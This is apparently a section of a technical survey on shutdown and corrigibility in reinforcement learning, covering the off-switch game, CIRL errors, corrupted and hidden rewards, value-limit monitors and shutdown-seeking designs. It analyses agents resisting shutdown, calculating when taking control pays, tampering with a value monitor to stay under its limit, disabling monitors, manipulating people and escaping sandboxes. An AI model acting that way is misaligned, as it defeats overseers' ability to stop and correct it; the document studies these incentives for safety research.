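Here μ is the mean of the robot's belief and σ² is its variance. E[π′] measures how much more likely the human is to allow an action as its value rises, and P(correction) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty favours waiting only if the human's choices reflect the action's value. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because the car knows fairly well what it should do and the toddler doesn't. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any belief and any kind of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

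Making the robot more uncertain strengthens its incentive to wait, but too much uncertainty makes it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that the robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. Uncertainty beyond that level lowers the value, and the loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues more broadly that technical solutions to shutdown resistance impose a high "safety tax" on performance. He thinks that whether this loss of performance is justified depends on how much agents resist shutdown and why, and that existing arguments do not settle this.

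The model also assumes that the human is the robot's only source of information about the action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable its off switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. Suppose the human is wrong 10 percent of the time, so that waiting is worth 6. If the robot could disable the switch and run a test that reveals the action's value but lowers the payoff by 0.5, it would expect a payoff of 7 − 0.5 = 6.5. The robot would bypass the human even though it is uncertain and wants what the human wants.

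*The Veto Variable* (2026) treats this as a serious limit on the result and conjectures, without proof, that real agents will usually have settled goals rather than uncertain ones. It also discusses Paul Christiano's rival view that rewarding deference in training may produce agents that reliably accept correction.

### When the agent's model of the reward is wrong

The off-switch result assumes that the robot has the right kind of uncertainty about the human's reward. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a programming error can remove the robot's incentive to defer. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a robot tries to maximise a human's reward while inferring that reward from the human's behaviour.

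In Carey's example, the robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. The risky action is therefore worth 2 or −50. The human recommends an action, and a correctly programmed robot infers θ from it.

In one case in ten, however, a sign error makes the robot believe that the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ. It expects at least 2 from that action whatever θ is, so no recommendation can change its choice, even though it is still uncertain about θ.

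The sign error and θ = 1 occur together 5 percent of the time, and the human then loses 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. The human gets 2 in 50 percent of cases and 1 in the other 45 percent, which raises the average by only 1.45, so the human would be better off without the robot.

Letting the human order a shutdown after the robot chooses the risky action doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects to earn more by continuing. Hard-coding the robot to obey the order solves this problem, since the human can then always recommend the safe action and shut down any robot that chooses the risky one. Working robots then earn 1 and faulty robots earn 0, for an average of 0.9.

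Even this protection fails if the faulty robot can avoid the state in which the command works. Carey considers two remedies:

- **A large reward for shutting down.** The faulty robot obeys the command, but working robots also choose to shut themselves down, so nobody benefits from them.
- **Compensation equal to what the robot would have expected to earn by continuing.** This is a simple version of utility indifference. The robot accepts shutdown if avoiding it has a small cost, but avoids shutdown if doing so brings a small gain, for instance because it can use the button's parts for something else.

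A trial period would not necessarily reveal the fault either. Carey considers a robot that follows human orders for a while and acts on its own only if it would have predicted those orders accurately. If the robot confuses a good action with a bad one, it would see the human repeatedly choosing what it takes to be a single action, predict this perfectly, and then do the bad action once the trial was over.

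Carey constructed these examples to show that the off-switch theorem can fail, so they don't indicate how often such errors would occur in practice. But they expose a problem with relying on the agent's ignorance of the reward function. Designers must still specify which functions are possible and how human behaviour bears on them, and they can get this wrong too. Carey recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even when the rest of the system contains serious errors. The agent must also have no incentive to remove or damage the module.

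### When the human does not know everything

The human in the original game knows at least as much as the robot. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, a human wants to delete some files with the help of an AI assistant. Only the human knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and only the assistant knows whether the deletion code is written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

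| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, a human with version 1.0 should refuse, because the average of 3 and −5 is negative. A human with version 2.0 should agree, so the average payoff is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to (3 + 0 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. So even an assistant that shares the human's goals may do best to bypass a perfectly rational human.

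Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring to the human is optimal if the assistant knows nothing relevant that the human doesn't also know. In other cases, giving the assistant less information can make it defer less, and so can giving the human more. These results concern information about the world in general, not the reward signal in particular. They show that withholding information can backfire, not that it usually does, and the model covers a single decision with a rational human whom the assistant can consult without penalty. Even so, a designer can't assume that an agent that knows less will depend more on people.

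Other models get agents to accept oversight without making them uncertain about human preferences. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) claims that, in an adapted version of Garber and colleagues' game, a small set of utility functions guarantees corrigibility, meaning that the agent accepts shutdown and correction. *The Oversight Game* (2025) studies when people with limited time should oversee an agent that doesn't learn their reward function.

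### Learning from a corrupted reward

False rewards can mislead an agent even if it treats its reward as evidence of what people want, rather than as something to maximise, and so seems to have no reason to wirehead. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues show this in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. In their model, a corrupt reward Markov decision process, each state has a true reward and an observed reward, and a corruption function determines how the two differ. For example, a household robot might discover that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so that it observes a reward of 1 when the true reward is 0.

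"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" (Everitt et al., 2017) measures performance by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent collects than an agent that knew the environment from the start. Its "no free lunch" theorem considers an agent that can't rule out any true reward function or any form of corruption. Whatever policy the agent follows, its worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy. For example, a robot that observes high reward in the shower may suspect that this reward is false, but it can't tell, because the reward for baking cakes could be the false one.

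The problem persists under much more favourable assumptions, where only a few states are corrupt, many states have a high true reward, and the agent can move around freely. An agent that maximises observed reward can still end up with almost the worst possible regret. So can an agent that tries to maximise true reward and uses observed reward only as evidence. Unless the second agent can find out which states are corrupt, it typically settles on the observed reward that seems the best sign of a high true reward, and a corrupt state may produce that observed reward.

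The remedy is to give the agent more information about rewards. A standard reinforcement learner learns the reward of a state only by being in it, so when a corrupt state gives a falsely high reward, the agent has no other evidence to check it against. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, which lets the agent learn about the reward of one state while it is in another. The household robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower has any value.

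Suppose there are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one state is corrupt. In each state, it observes that the first state's reward is 0 and the second's is 1. If either reward were wrong, both states would have to be corrupt, so both rewards must be right. A standard learner observes each state's reward only from that state, so it can't rule out that both true rewards are 0, or that both are 1.

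More generally, if at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward in either of two ways. It can observe the reward from a state known to be safe, which careful human evaluations could make possible when the agent is back in the laboratory. It can also take a majority vote among observations from more than 2q states, so five are enough when two are corrupt. Stories that convey human values could provide these observations, because an agent could hear them in many places.

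Observing human behaviour is less reliable, because the behaviour an agent sees usually bears only on nearby states. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues describe a CIRL agent that misperceives the human's actions in one state, concludes that the human prefers that state, and stays there. A similar error could occur in the off-switch game, where the robot's deference is useful only if the robot perceives the human's decision correctly.

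If the agent can't check its rewards in this way, it can still limit the damage by choosing less greedily. A quantilising agent finds the states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold and picks one at random. If high rewards are common and at most 0.1 percent of states are corrupt, the agent's average regret is at most about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a small grid world with several goal tiles worth 0.9 and one corrupt tile that had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Over 100 runs of a million steps each, the agents' average rewards per step were as follows:

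| Agent | Observed reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.924 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning (chooses better actions more often) | 0.657 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.8 | 0.915 | 0.765 |

The quantilising agent did far better on average, but it sometimes picked the corrupt tile, so its true reward varied widely between runs (standard deviation 0.32).

This method offers some support for hiding the size of the reward. A quantilising agent needs to know only whether a state's reward exceeds the threshold, so a designer could conceal the exact number without making the agent perform worse. But the protection comes from choosing at random among the qualifying states. An agent that saw only "above" or "below" and always went to the nearest qualifying state could still spend all its time on the corrupt tile.

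### Rewards the agent never perceives

In a more extreme case, the agent never sees its reward. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, a mathematical post, analyzes when such an agent can still learn to do well. Researchers have tested a related model in experiments, the monitored decision process, in which a separate monitor sometimes reveals the reward.

Some of these problems are impossible to learn. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. Under one hypothesis, only the first action earns a reward of 1, and under the other, only the second does. Everything the agent can observe is the same in both cases, so more experience doesn't help it tell which hypothesis is true. If the hypotheses are equally likely, every policy earns an average of 0.5 per step, while an agent that knew which was true would earn 1.

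The post therefore requires the reward to depend on differences that the agent could in principle detect. It calls such a reward an instrumental reward function, and proves that for any such function there is an experiment that eventually ends and gives an unbiased estimate of the reward at the moment the experiment began. For example, a robot might have to sort gold and silver balls by weight without knowing which metal is heavier. It can see each ball's colour but not whether it has sorted the ball correctly, so it has to weigh some.

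The experiment can interfere with the agent's goal. In another example, an agent uses levers to make paperclips inside a closed box. It can open a shutter to look inside, but opening it makes the machinery move chaotically and ruins the paperclips. The agent has to look occasionally to learn what the levers do, and keep the shutter closed the rest of the time.

The post derives a bound on the agent's regret under two further conditions. The experiment must end within a limited time on average, and the environment must contain no traps, meaning mistakes the agent can't recover from. The bound applies to a simplified case in which the agent can observe which state it is in but may not know what that state is worth. The learning method alternates between acting on a plausible hypothesis about the environment and pausing to run the reward experiment. Not perceiving the reward adds to the agent's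 regret, partly because the agent loses reward during these pauses.

These results create a dilemma for designers who want to conceal the reward. If they block every experiment that could reveal it, the agent can't learn its task from experience. If they allow one, a capable agent will use it to find out what they have hidden. The post suggests that an experiment could consist of asking a human, which takes too many resources to do all the time. If asking were the only way to learn about the reward, the agent would need people for the same reason as the robot in the off-switch game, but the designers would have to block every other source of information.

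Shutdown doesn't fit easily into this framework, because an agent that is switched off can't recover, and the regret bound excludes such traps. The post suggests combining imperceptible rewards with delegative reinforcement learning, in which an agent can hand decisions to an external advisor who knows which mistakes are irreversible. If the advisor would respond by shutting the agent down, the agent would assist with its own shutdown. The same rule would cover creating other agents, which may also be irreversible. The post sketches the assumptions needed for such a result but leaves the proof to future work.

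## What theory says about agents that can be switched off by a value limit

If an agent takes a value limit into account when it learns or plans, being stopped by that limit becomes part of its task. Its behaviour near the limit then depends on whether ending the run is worth more to it than continuing. Most of the relevant theory is about termination in general, but much of it also applies to value limits.

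### How the sign of the reward matters

Suppose the end of a run has a value of 0 and the discount factor is 0.9. An agent that earns a reward of 1 on every step has a value of 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. Stopping it would reduce that value to 0, so the agent would give up any amount of reward smaller than 10 to prevent a stop. An agent that earns −1 on every step has a value of −10, so it would accept any one-off loss smaller than 10 to end its run at once.

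Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove a general version of this for idealised agents that maximise expected reward. In their model, the probabilities of an agent's possible next observations can add up to less than 1. They interpret the shortfall as the probability of death, after which the agent observes nothing and takes no more actions. They show that, for these agents, death is equivalent to entering a permanent state with a reward of 0. Even without a concept of death, an agent that knows its environment therefore avoids certain death if its rewards are never negative and it has some better option, and seeks death if its rewards are always negative.

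Adding the same amount to every reward normally doesn't change what an agent does, but it can change whether the agent switches itself off. If the designers of the warehouse robot subtract 1 from every reward, all its values fall by 10. Going outside for boxes drops from 4.74 to −5.26, and sorting drops from 4 to −6. The robot still prefers going outside to sorting by the same margin, but an off button worth 0 has gone from its worst option to its best. With a smaller shift, the choice can depend on what the robot has learned. If the designers subtract 0.45 instead, sorting is worth −0.5 and going outside is worth 0.24, so a robot that knew only how to sort would press the button, and one that had also learned to go outside would not.

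An agent that doesn't know its environment may also underestimate the risk of being stopped. Martin and colleagues show this for AIXI, an uncomputable theoretical agent that can learn any computable environment. Each time AIXI survives a risk, it becomes more confident that there was none, because the only evidence to the contrary would be its own death. For example, an agent might start out thinking that no risk and a 10 percent risk on every step are equally likely. After 20 steps without a stop, it puts the probability of the risky case at about 11 percent, even if that case is the true one. This applies only to risks the agent has taken, so an agent that has always kept away from a cliff can still believe that jumping off would kill it.

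A monitor that checks the value estimates only occasionally could stop deterring the agent from crossing the limit, since the agent would sometimes cross it without being switched off. The problem is smaller if designers restart the agent with its memory intact, because its data then still include the earlier shutdowns.

### Termination penalties in engineering

Engineers meet the same effect when they train controllers in simulation and end any run that breaks a safety limit. Traue, Book and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Reinforcement Learning Environment Toolbox for Intelligent Electric Motor Control*, describe software in which an agent controls a motor and earns more reward the more closely the motor follows a target, such as a set speed. The run ends if a quantity such as the current exceeds the motor's limits. Some of the available reward functions range from −1 for the worst control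 to 0 for perfect control, so an agent could improve its total by breaking a limit early. To prevent this, the toolbox offers a final penalty of

−1 / (1 − γ)

With a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty is −10. This equals the value of earning the worst possible reward forever, so breaking a limit is never better than continuing. The toolbox also has reward functions with 1 added, which range from 0 to 1, and for these a final reward of 0 is enough.

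Traue and colleagues trained ten agents for 7.5 million steps with one of the positive reward functions, which removed the incentive to break the limits, but the agents broke them about as often at the end of training as at the start. The researchers suggest this could be because the best control keeps the current near its maximum, where the random noise added for exploration easily pushes it over.

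The penalty also has to be larger if the harm takes time to arrive. A car may be moving too fast to avoid a pedestrian several seconds before it hits them. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, treat an unsafe state as a permanent one that earns −C on every step. They prove that an optimal agent avoids unsafe states, and any state that leads inevitably to one, if

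C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

Here r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest rewards, and H is the maximum number of steps between the point of no return and the unsafe state. The proof compares the best case on the unsafe path, where the agent earns r_max on each of the H steps before the penalty begins, with the worst case on the safe path, where it earns only r_min forever.

With rewards between −1 and 0, a discount factor of 0.9 and no delay, C must exceed 1, which gives a total penalty of −10, the same as in the motor toolbox. With a delay of ten steps, C must exceed 2.87, which gives a total penalty of about −29.

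The proof assumes that each action has one certain outcome. In tests with simulated robots, Thomas and colleagues found that a larger C led to fewer safety violations but slower learning of the task. They also removed the "alive bonus", a constant reward for each step the robot stays upright, from three of the four tasks. This bonus discourages falling for the same reason that a positive shift discourages pressing an off button.

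### An agent that knows about the value limit

With a limit of 6, the warehouse robot's run ends on its ninth press of the box counter. Suppose a more capable robot keeps the same table of value estimates but also plans ahead, and knows both the limit and how quickly the table changes. It could choose among these plans:

| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Honest work throughout | 4.74 |
| Press until the limit ends the run on the ninth press | 6.13 |
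| Press eight times, then sort boxes for good | 7.42 |
| Press at every step while holding the estimate below 6 | 10 |

The stop does not deter this robot, because nine presses are worth more than working honestly forever. The stop would have to come by the sixth press to make tampering the worse choice, or the designers could add a penalty of more than 3.2 on the ninth press. But a penalty affects only a plan that trips the limit, so it gives the robot no reason to avoid the other two forms of tampering, which are also worth more than honest work.

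The robot might hold its estimate down by editing the table, if it could reach it, or by exploiting the learning rule. After eight presses the entry is 5.87. If the robot then jammed the counter and pressed it once for no reward, the entry would fall to 5.58, leaving room for one more rewarded press. The monitor would read acceptable values while the tampering continued.

An ordinary Q-learner can't plan around the limit like this, but it may not learn to stay below the limit either. Suppose the designers record the ninth press as the end of the run and restart the robot with its Q-table intact. The target for that press is 1, so the entry for pressing falls to 3.44 and the robot goes back to delivering boxes. After two chance presses, the entry is above 4.74 again, and the robot resumes pressing until the next stop. It can't tell which press will end the run, because its state description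 doesn't include its Q-table.

Negative rewards would give the robot a reason to trip the limit. If the designers subtract 1 from every reward, they must also lower the limit by 10, from 6 to −4. Honest work is then worth −5.26 and ending the run is worth 0, so the robot gains by tripping the limit in any way it can. Crossing the limit would no longer be good evidence that the robot had found an unintended source of reward.

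A response milder than shutdown weakens these incentives. A five-step pause reduces a value of 10 to 5.9, whereas shutdown reduces it to 0. An alert reduces the value only if what the human does next reduces it. Some learning rules ignore interruptions, and under those rules a pause does not reduce the value.

### When resisting a stop pays

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates how much reward an agent would give up to remove the risk of shutdown. In the model, an agent that cooperates earns a reward of 1 on each step and faces a fixed probability p on each step that people will shut it down for good. It can instead use one step to take control, which carries a one-off penalty of C, and never face shutdown again.

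- Cooperating is worth 1 / (1 − γ(1 − p)).
- Taking control is worth γ / (1 − γ) − C.

The agent gains by taking control if

C < γ / (1 − γ) − 1 / (1 − γ(1 − p))

With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10 percent risk per step, the agent would sacrifice reward to take control up to a threshold of 9 − 5.26 = 3.74 steps' worth. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1 percent risk, the threshold rises to 48.75. An agent with a discount factor of 0.5 would not take control even if there were no penalty for doing so and the risk were 50 percent. Lowering the discount factor therefore reduces the incentive to resist, but Saklakov notes that a short-sighted agent may also be poor at long-term tasks.

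The model assumes that attempts to take control always succeed. If a failed attempt ended the run, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10 percent risk of being switched off would need about a 58 percent chance of success for an attempt to be worthwhile, even if the attempt itself carried no penalty.

The model also assumes that rewards are positive. Saklakov treats reward functions that favour shutdown as pathological exceptions, but the motor toolbox's negative reward functions favour shutdown if the user sets no penalty. In this model, an agent that earns −1 per step never gains by taking control, because that only prolongs its losses.

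Saklakov also argues that if an agent would lose nothing by taking control, and both sides know it, people have reason to shut it down first, so cooperation is unstable. An aligned agent never takes control, but this is because the model represents alignment as a very large penalty for confrontation. The result therefore gives designers a goal but no method for reaching it.

With a value limit, an agent's risk of being switched off depends on what it does. A robot that works as intended never crosses a well-chosen limit, so it would lose reward by spending a step on disabling the monitor. A robot that intends to tamper can disable the monitor and then press the counter forever, which is worth 9 minus the reward it loses by disabling the monitor, compared with 4.74 for working as intended. A limit set too low would also give robots that work as intended a motive to resist.

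### Agents whose goal is to be shut down

The designs of Goldstein and Robinson and of Conitzer make shutdown the agent's goal. Martin and colleagues had already suggested a similar idea, in which an agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was competent enough. Its designers would not have to specify or enforce a stopping condition. But Martin and colleagues warn that such an agent would itself be a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a significant design challenge.

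Goldstein and Robinson propose defining shutdown as, for instance, computing use below some threshold, and training for it by rewarding an agent whenever it presses a shutdown button. But the agent might learn to value the button instead of the shutdown, and disconnect the button so it can keep pressing it. They suggest that consistently negative rewards might avoid this. A commenter on a forum draft of the paper adds that a general-purpose model might learn to look for the button only in the environment where pressing it had earned a reward.

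A shutdown goal reduces one problem with bounded goals, which is that the agent keeps trying to become more certain of success. Goldstein and Robinson call this entrenchment, and point out that an agent can't do it after it has shut down. The agent might still take precautions beforehand, especially if the shutdown is temporary and it has another goal to return to. It might also resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal, since losing that goal would make it less likely to shut down.

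The main objection is that a shutdown-seeking agent could manipulate people into switching it off. Goldstein and Robinson reply that this would only stop the agent, causing lost work but not serious harm. Developers could limit this loss by testing their methods on shutdown-seeking agents and then deploying agents with other goals, although the deployed agents would lack the safeguard.

Their reply assumes that the manipulation itself is harmless. Another commenter argues that for many difficult tasks, the quickest way to get switched off is to fail catastrophically, so the agent has an incentive to cause harm or threaten it. A third suggests committing to shut the agent down as soon as it makes a plausible threat. That would reduce the harm, but threats would then be the easiest way to get shut down, and the agent would have little reason to do any work.

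Conitzer places a weaker sandbox inside a stronger one and tries to give the agent an easier way out of the inner sandbox than harming people. If designers are worried about manipulation, they can add puzzles about what other people are thinking, and solving one opens the inner sandbox. The puzzles need to be easier than manipulating the people the agent talks to.

The wording of the goal matters too. If the goal is to press the button, the AI may find a way to press it without being shut down, and then gather resources to make sure the press counted. If the goal is to be off, it may choose a destructive way to shut down. Conitzer suggests combining the two into a goal of shutting down by pressing the button. He also suggests that research on limiting an AI's side effects might help designers specify a graceful shutdown.

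A design that works well for a long time creates another danger, because people may come to depend on the AI before it escapes. Going back to an older version may not help, because if a widely publicised discovery made the escape possible, the older version could use it too. Conitzer therefore prefers puzzles that an AI either solves at once or never solves. He also expects some AIs to waste effort trying to escape, but thinks designers can make giving up early the best choice.

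Conitzer sketches a proof that developers who followed this approach would never create a dangerous AI. It rests on four assumptions:

- For every dangerous level of capability, some lower level is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- Developers test an AI between those two levels before they try anything stronger.
- That AI escapes at once and presses the button.
- The developers then stop building stronger AI.

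He calls these assumptions rather strong. The second fails if capabilities jump suddenly, and the last fails if the developers just strengthen the inner sandbox after each shutdown. A value limit has the same weakness, because if the warehouse robot keeps stopping at 6, its operators may raise the limit to 8 without finding out why.

### Detecting a badly specified goal

*Detect Goodhart and shut down*, a forum post, proposes a shutdown rule based on the agent's plan rather than the size of a value estimate. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise for it. The post compares this to overfitting in machine learning, where a model fits its training data but fails on new data. Researchers detect overfitting by testing the model on held-back data, and the post suggests holding back part of the goal in the same way.

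For example, the goal might be to have hot coffee on a user's desk in five minutes. The designers withhold other requirements from the agent, such as no loud noises in the house, normal energy use and the same number of people in the building. A plan that also meets these requirements has passed a test it was not designed to pass. If a plan fails, the goal probably contains a loophole.

This stops working when the planner knows about the check, because a clever planner will try to get around it. The post therefore gives the agent a conditional goal of pursuing the original goal if it is correctly specified and shutting down otherwise. To decide which to do, the agent simulates how it would plan if it had only the original goal, then checks the result against the withheld requirements. The simulated planner must not know about the check, so the scheme combines shutdown with a form of concealment,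 although it hides the test rather than the reward.

One reply to the post is that people often want unexpected solutions, and a system that blocks loopholes will block some of these too. The discussion largely settles on separating requirements that rule out only plans nobody wants, such as keeping the number of people in the house the same, from those that reflect what the designers expect. Requiring the agent to use the kettle in the kitchen is of the second kind, and could rule out a better way of making coffee.

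A more serious reply is that the agent has an incentive to rig the test. If success is worth 10 and shutdown is worth 8, the agent gains by making a bad plan pass. If shutdown is worth 12, it gains by making a good plan fail. The post recommends valuing shutdown above success as an "escape valve", so that an agent that rigs the test will rig it towards shutdown. This is safer, but such an agent might never do any useful work.

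The post's author denies that the agent would rig the test if its goal were set up properly. Someone may hope for a negative medical test without falsifying it, because they need the true result to decide what to do next. The commenter answers that the agent has a use for a true result only if it already wants what people want, and suggests training it to have no preference between outcomes that differ in whether its plan passes. The author thinks this kind of indifference creates other problems. In the author's scheme, the agent must instead treat the correctness of its goal as a fixed fact, like a past event, which it can discover but not change. The author concedes that building this belief into an advanced AI could be very difficult.

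## Experiments in which the agent sees only part of its reward

Researchers have measured how much hiding rewards hinders an agent in small simulated worlds, where a separate process decides at each step whether the agent sees its reward. When that process hides a reward, the agent's learning rule doesn't receive it either. Most concealment designs are less strict, so they would probably hinder an agent less than the results below suggest.

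These experiments measure how well the agent learns. None of them gives the agent an off switch to resist or a reward sensor to falsify, so they provide evidence about how much capability the agent loses when reward is concealed, but not about whether it stays under control.

### The monitored Markov decision process

*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) describes a household robot that learns from its owner and from sensors around the home. If it spills water while the owner is out, it receives no negative reward, but the spill is just as bad. The robot should not learn that everything is equally acceptable when nobody is watching, or that it can avoid bad feedback by breaking the sensors.

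Their model adds a second process, the monitor, to an ordinary Markov decision process. The monitor has its own states, actions and rewards. Each step runs as follows:

1. The agent observes the state of the environment and the state of the monitor, such as whether a sensor is on.
2. It chooses an action for each, such as "wash the dish" and "ask the owner".
3. The environment generates an environment reward for the dish, and the monitor generates a monitor reward, which is often a cost for asking.
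4. The agent sees the monitor reward. In place of the environment reward, it sees either a number or the symbol ⊥, which means "unobservable".

The agent's goal is to maximise the discounted sum of both rewards, including every environment reward that appeared to it as ⊥. If e stands for the environment reward and m for the monitor reward, then

return = (e₁ + m₁) + γ (e₂ + m₂) + γ² (e₃ + m₃) + …

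The symbol ⊥ is different from a reward of 0. An agent that treats ⊥ as 0 would learn that spilling water out of sight is harmless.

A Q-learner still needs a number for its update, so it keeps a table of the average reward it has seen for each action in each state, and uses that average whenever it sees ⊥. If it has seen rewards of 1, 1 and 0.7 for washing a dish, it counts a wash with an unseen reward as 0.9. Parisi and colleagues show that a version of Q-learning with such a table converges to the best policy under certain conditions. The agent must be able to see every environment reward under some circumstances, and the monitor must be truthful, meaning it reveals either the true reward or nothing. The truthfulness condition excludes the corrupted rewards that Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues studied.

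### The button and the two coins

Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, use a corridor to show why hidden rewards are hard to learn from. A small coin lies at the left end and a large coin at the right end, and the agent starts one cell away from the small coin. It sees what a coin is worth only if it has first pushed a button to turn on the monitor, and monitoring reduces its reward.

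To put numbers on this, suppose the corridor has six cells, the coins are worth 0.1 and 1, and collecting either one ends the run. The button is in the starting cell, pushing it takes one step, and every step after that costs 0.2. With a discount factor of 0.9, the main plans are worth:

| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Take the small coin with the monitor off | 0.10 |
| Take the large coin with the monitor off | 0.73 |
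| Push the button, then take the large coin | 0.04 |

In the last plan, the agent collects the coin one step later, when it is worth 0.656, and the penalties for four monitored steps total 0.619. The best policy is therefore to walk to the large coin and take it without seeing the reward. But an agent that has never pushed the button can't know which coin is larger.

Many agents explore by optimism. They start with high value estimates for everything, choose the action with the highest estimate, and lower that estimate if the reward is lower than expected. Suppose the agent initially values both coins at 1. If it could see its rewards, it would take the left coin, lower that estimate to 0.1, and try the right coin next. With the monitor off, it takes the left coin, sees ⊥, and doesn't change the estimate. Going left still seems worth 1, and going right only 0.73 because the coin is farther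 away. Pushing the button seems worse than either because it adds a cost. The agent therefore takes the small coin on every run.

More feedback elsewhere does not solve this. Even if each empty cell gives a visible penalty that grows with its distance from the large coin, the optimistic agent still goes left, because reaching the nearer coin ends the penalties sooner.

In all the test problems that Parisi and colleagues built, the best policy does not use monitoring, and in the button version it turns the monitor off if it was on at the start. If the monitor were a human overseer, the agent would have learned to dismiss the overseer. This happens because monitoring reduces the agent's total reward, not because rewards are hidden. A designer could instead set the monitor reward to zero or give the agent a small positive reward for being monitored.

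### Exploring without regard to reward

The remedy that Parisi and colleagues propose is to keep exploration separate from the value estimates. The agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state, and makes the least-tried combination its goal. It then calculates

β = log t / N

where t is the number of steps so far and N is how often it has tried that combination. If β is above a threshold, which was 0.01 in the experiments, the agent heads for its goal. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest Q-value. After 40,000 steps, it would still be exploring unless it had tried every combination at least 1,060 times.

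The agent finds its way to a goal using a separate set of value estimates, which it learns from an artificial reward of 1 for reaching that goal. Because the agent can always see this reward, it eventually pushes the button, no matter how low the Q-value for doing so, and uses what it then sees to correct the Q-values.

The researchers tested this method in eight small worlds, most of them grids with a large coin worth 1 and distracting coins worth 0.1. They combined each world with five monitors of varying difficulty. The table gives the training time they allowed in a corridor of 20 cells:

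| Monitor | How the agent sees its reward | Training steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | Always visible | 30,000 |
| Random | Non-zero rewards are visible half the time | 30,000 |
| Button | Turn the monitor on, at 0.2 per step | 60,000 |
| Ask | Ask at any step, for 0.2 | 90,000 |
| Random experts | Pick the one expert of four who is available, for 0.2 | 300,000 |
| Level up | Carry out a correct sequence of actions, at 0.2 each | 600,000 |

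The researchers chose these step counts according to the difficulty of the monitor, so they aren't measured learning times. They still give a rough idea of scale, since the agent trained for twenty times as many steps in the same corridor with the hardest monitor as with no monitor.

The comparison included five other ways of exploring: pure optimism, random actions, and three methods that favour rarely tried actions. Across 100 runs of each, these learned fairly quickly when all rewards were visible. When some rewards were hidden, only the new method found the best policy in the vast majority of runs across all worlds and monitors. Even the random monitor, which the agent can't influence, made other methods settle on worse policies. The new method's advantage was not significant in River Swim, where a current often pushes the agent back. In one run there with the button monitor, the new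 method tried each combination between 374 and 3,425 times, while the other methods left some untried.

This thoroughness lowers the agent's total reward during training. In a six-by-six grid with the ask monitor, the agent saw about 7,500 rewards in 15,000 steps. Each one it saw subtracted 0.2 from its total, for a loss of about 1,500, the value of 1,500 large coins. The published scores don't include this loss because they come from separate test runs in which the agent stops exploring and follows its best current policy.

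### Rewards that the agent can never see

If some rewards are always hidden, no amount of exploration will show which policy is best. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, 2025) instead look for a minimax-optimal policy, the one that would be best if every reward the agent can never see had the lowest possible value.

In one example, an agent has three options. One leads to a snake and another to gold bars. The third leads to either a snake or a treasure chest, but the agent can never see which. In one experiment with this setup, a snake is worth −10, gold 0.1 and treasure 1, so a minimax agent treats the third option as worth −10 and takes the gold.

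Such caution can make the agent miss out on reward. If there were a 95 percent chance of treasure, the third option would yield 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 on average, more than four times as much as the gold. The minimax agent would still refuse it. A designer could use this caution to keep the agent out of an area by permanently hiding the rewards there, but the agent would then do no useful work in that area either.

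Pessimism also discourages an agent from looking at rewards that it could see if it tried. The algorithm that Kazemipour and colleagues propose, Monitored MBIE-EB, therefore sets aside some episodes for looking. In these episodes, the agent gets an artificial reward for trying actions whose environment reward it has never seen. This incentive shrinks as attempts fail. After n failures, the algorithm assumes that the chance of seeing the reward on the next attempt is at most

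1 − e^(−c/n)

where c sets how confident it has to be. With c = 3, this upper limit is 63 percent after 3 failures, 9.5 percent after 30 and 1 percent after 300. In the other episodes, the agent follows the policy that looks best when it assumes the worst about the rewards it has never seen.

Kazemipour and colleagues prove a limit on how long this takes. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the number of steps on which the agent's policy is more than ε worse than the minimax-optimal one grows no faster than

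(states × actions × H) / (ε³ (1 − γ)⁵ ρ)

Here H is the maximum length of an episode, and ρ is the smallest non-zero probability of seeing a reward. Revealing rewards 5 percent of the time, rather than every time, multiplies this limit by 20. The researchers also show, in a simpler setting, that no algorithm could depend much less on ρ. Because ρ excludes rewards that the agent can never see, hiding a reward completely can shorten the learning time compared with showing it very rarely. The agent then learns a more cautious policy, which may earn less reward.

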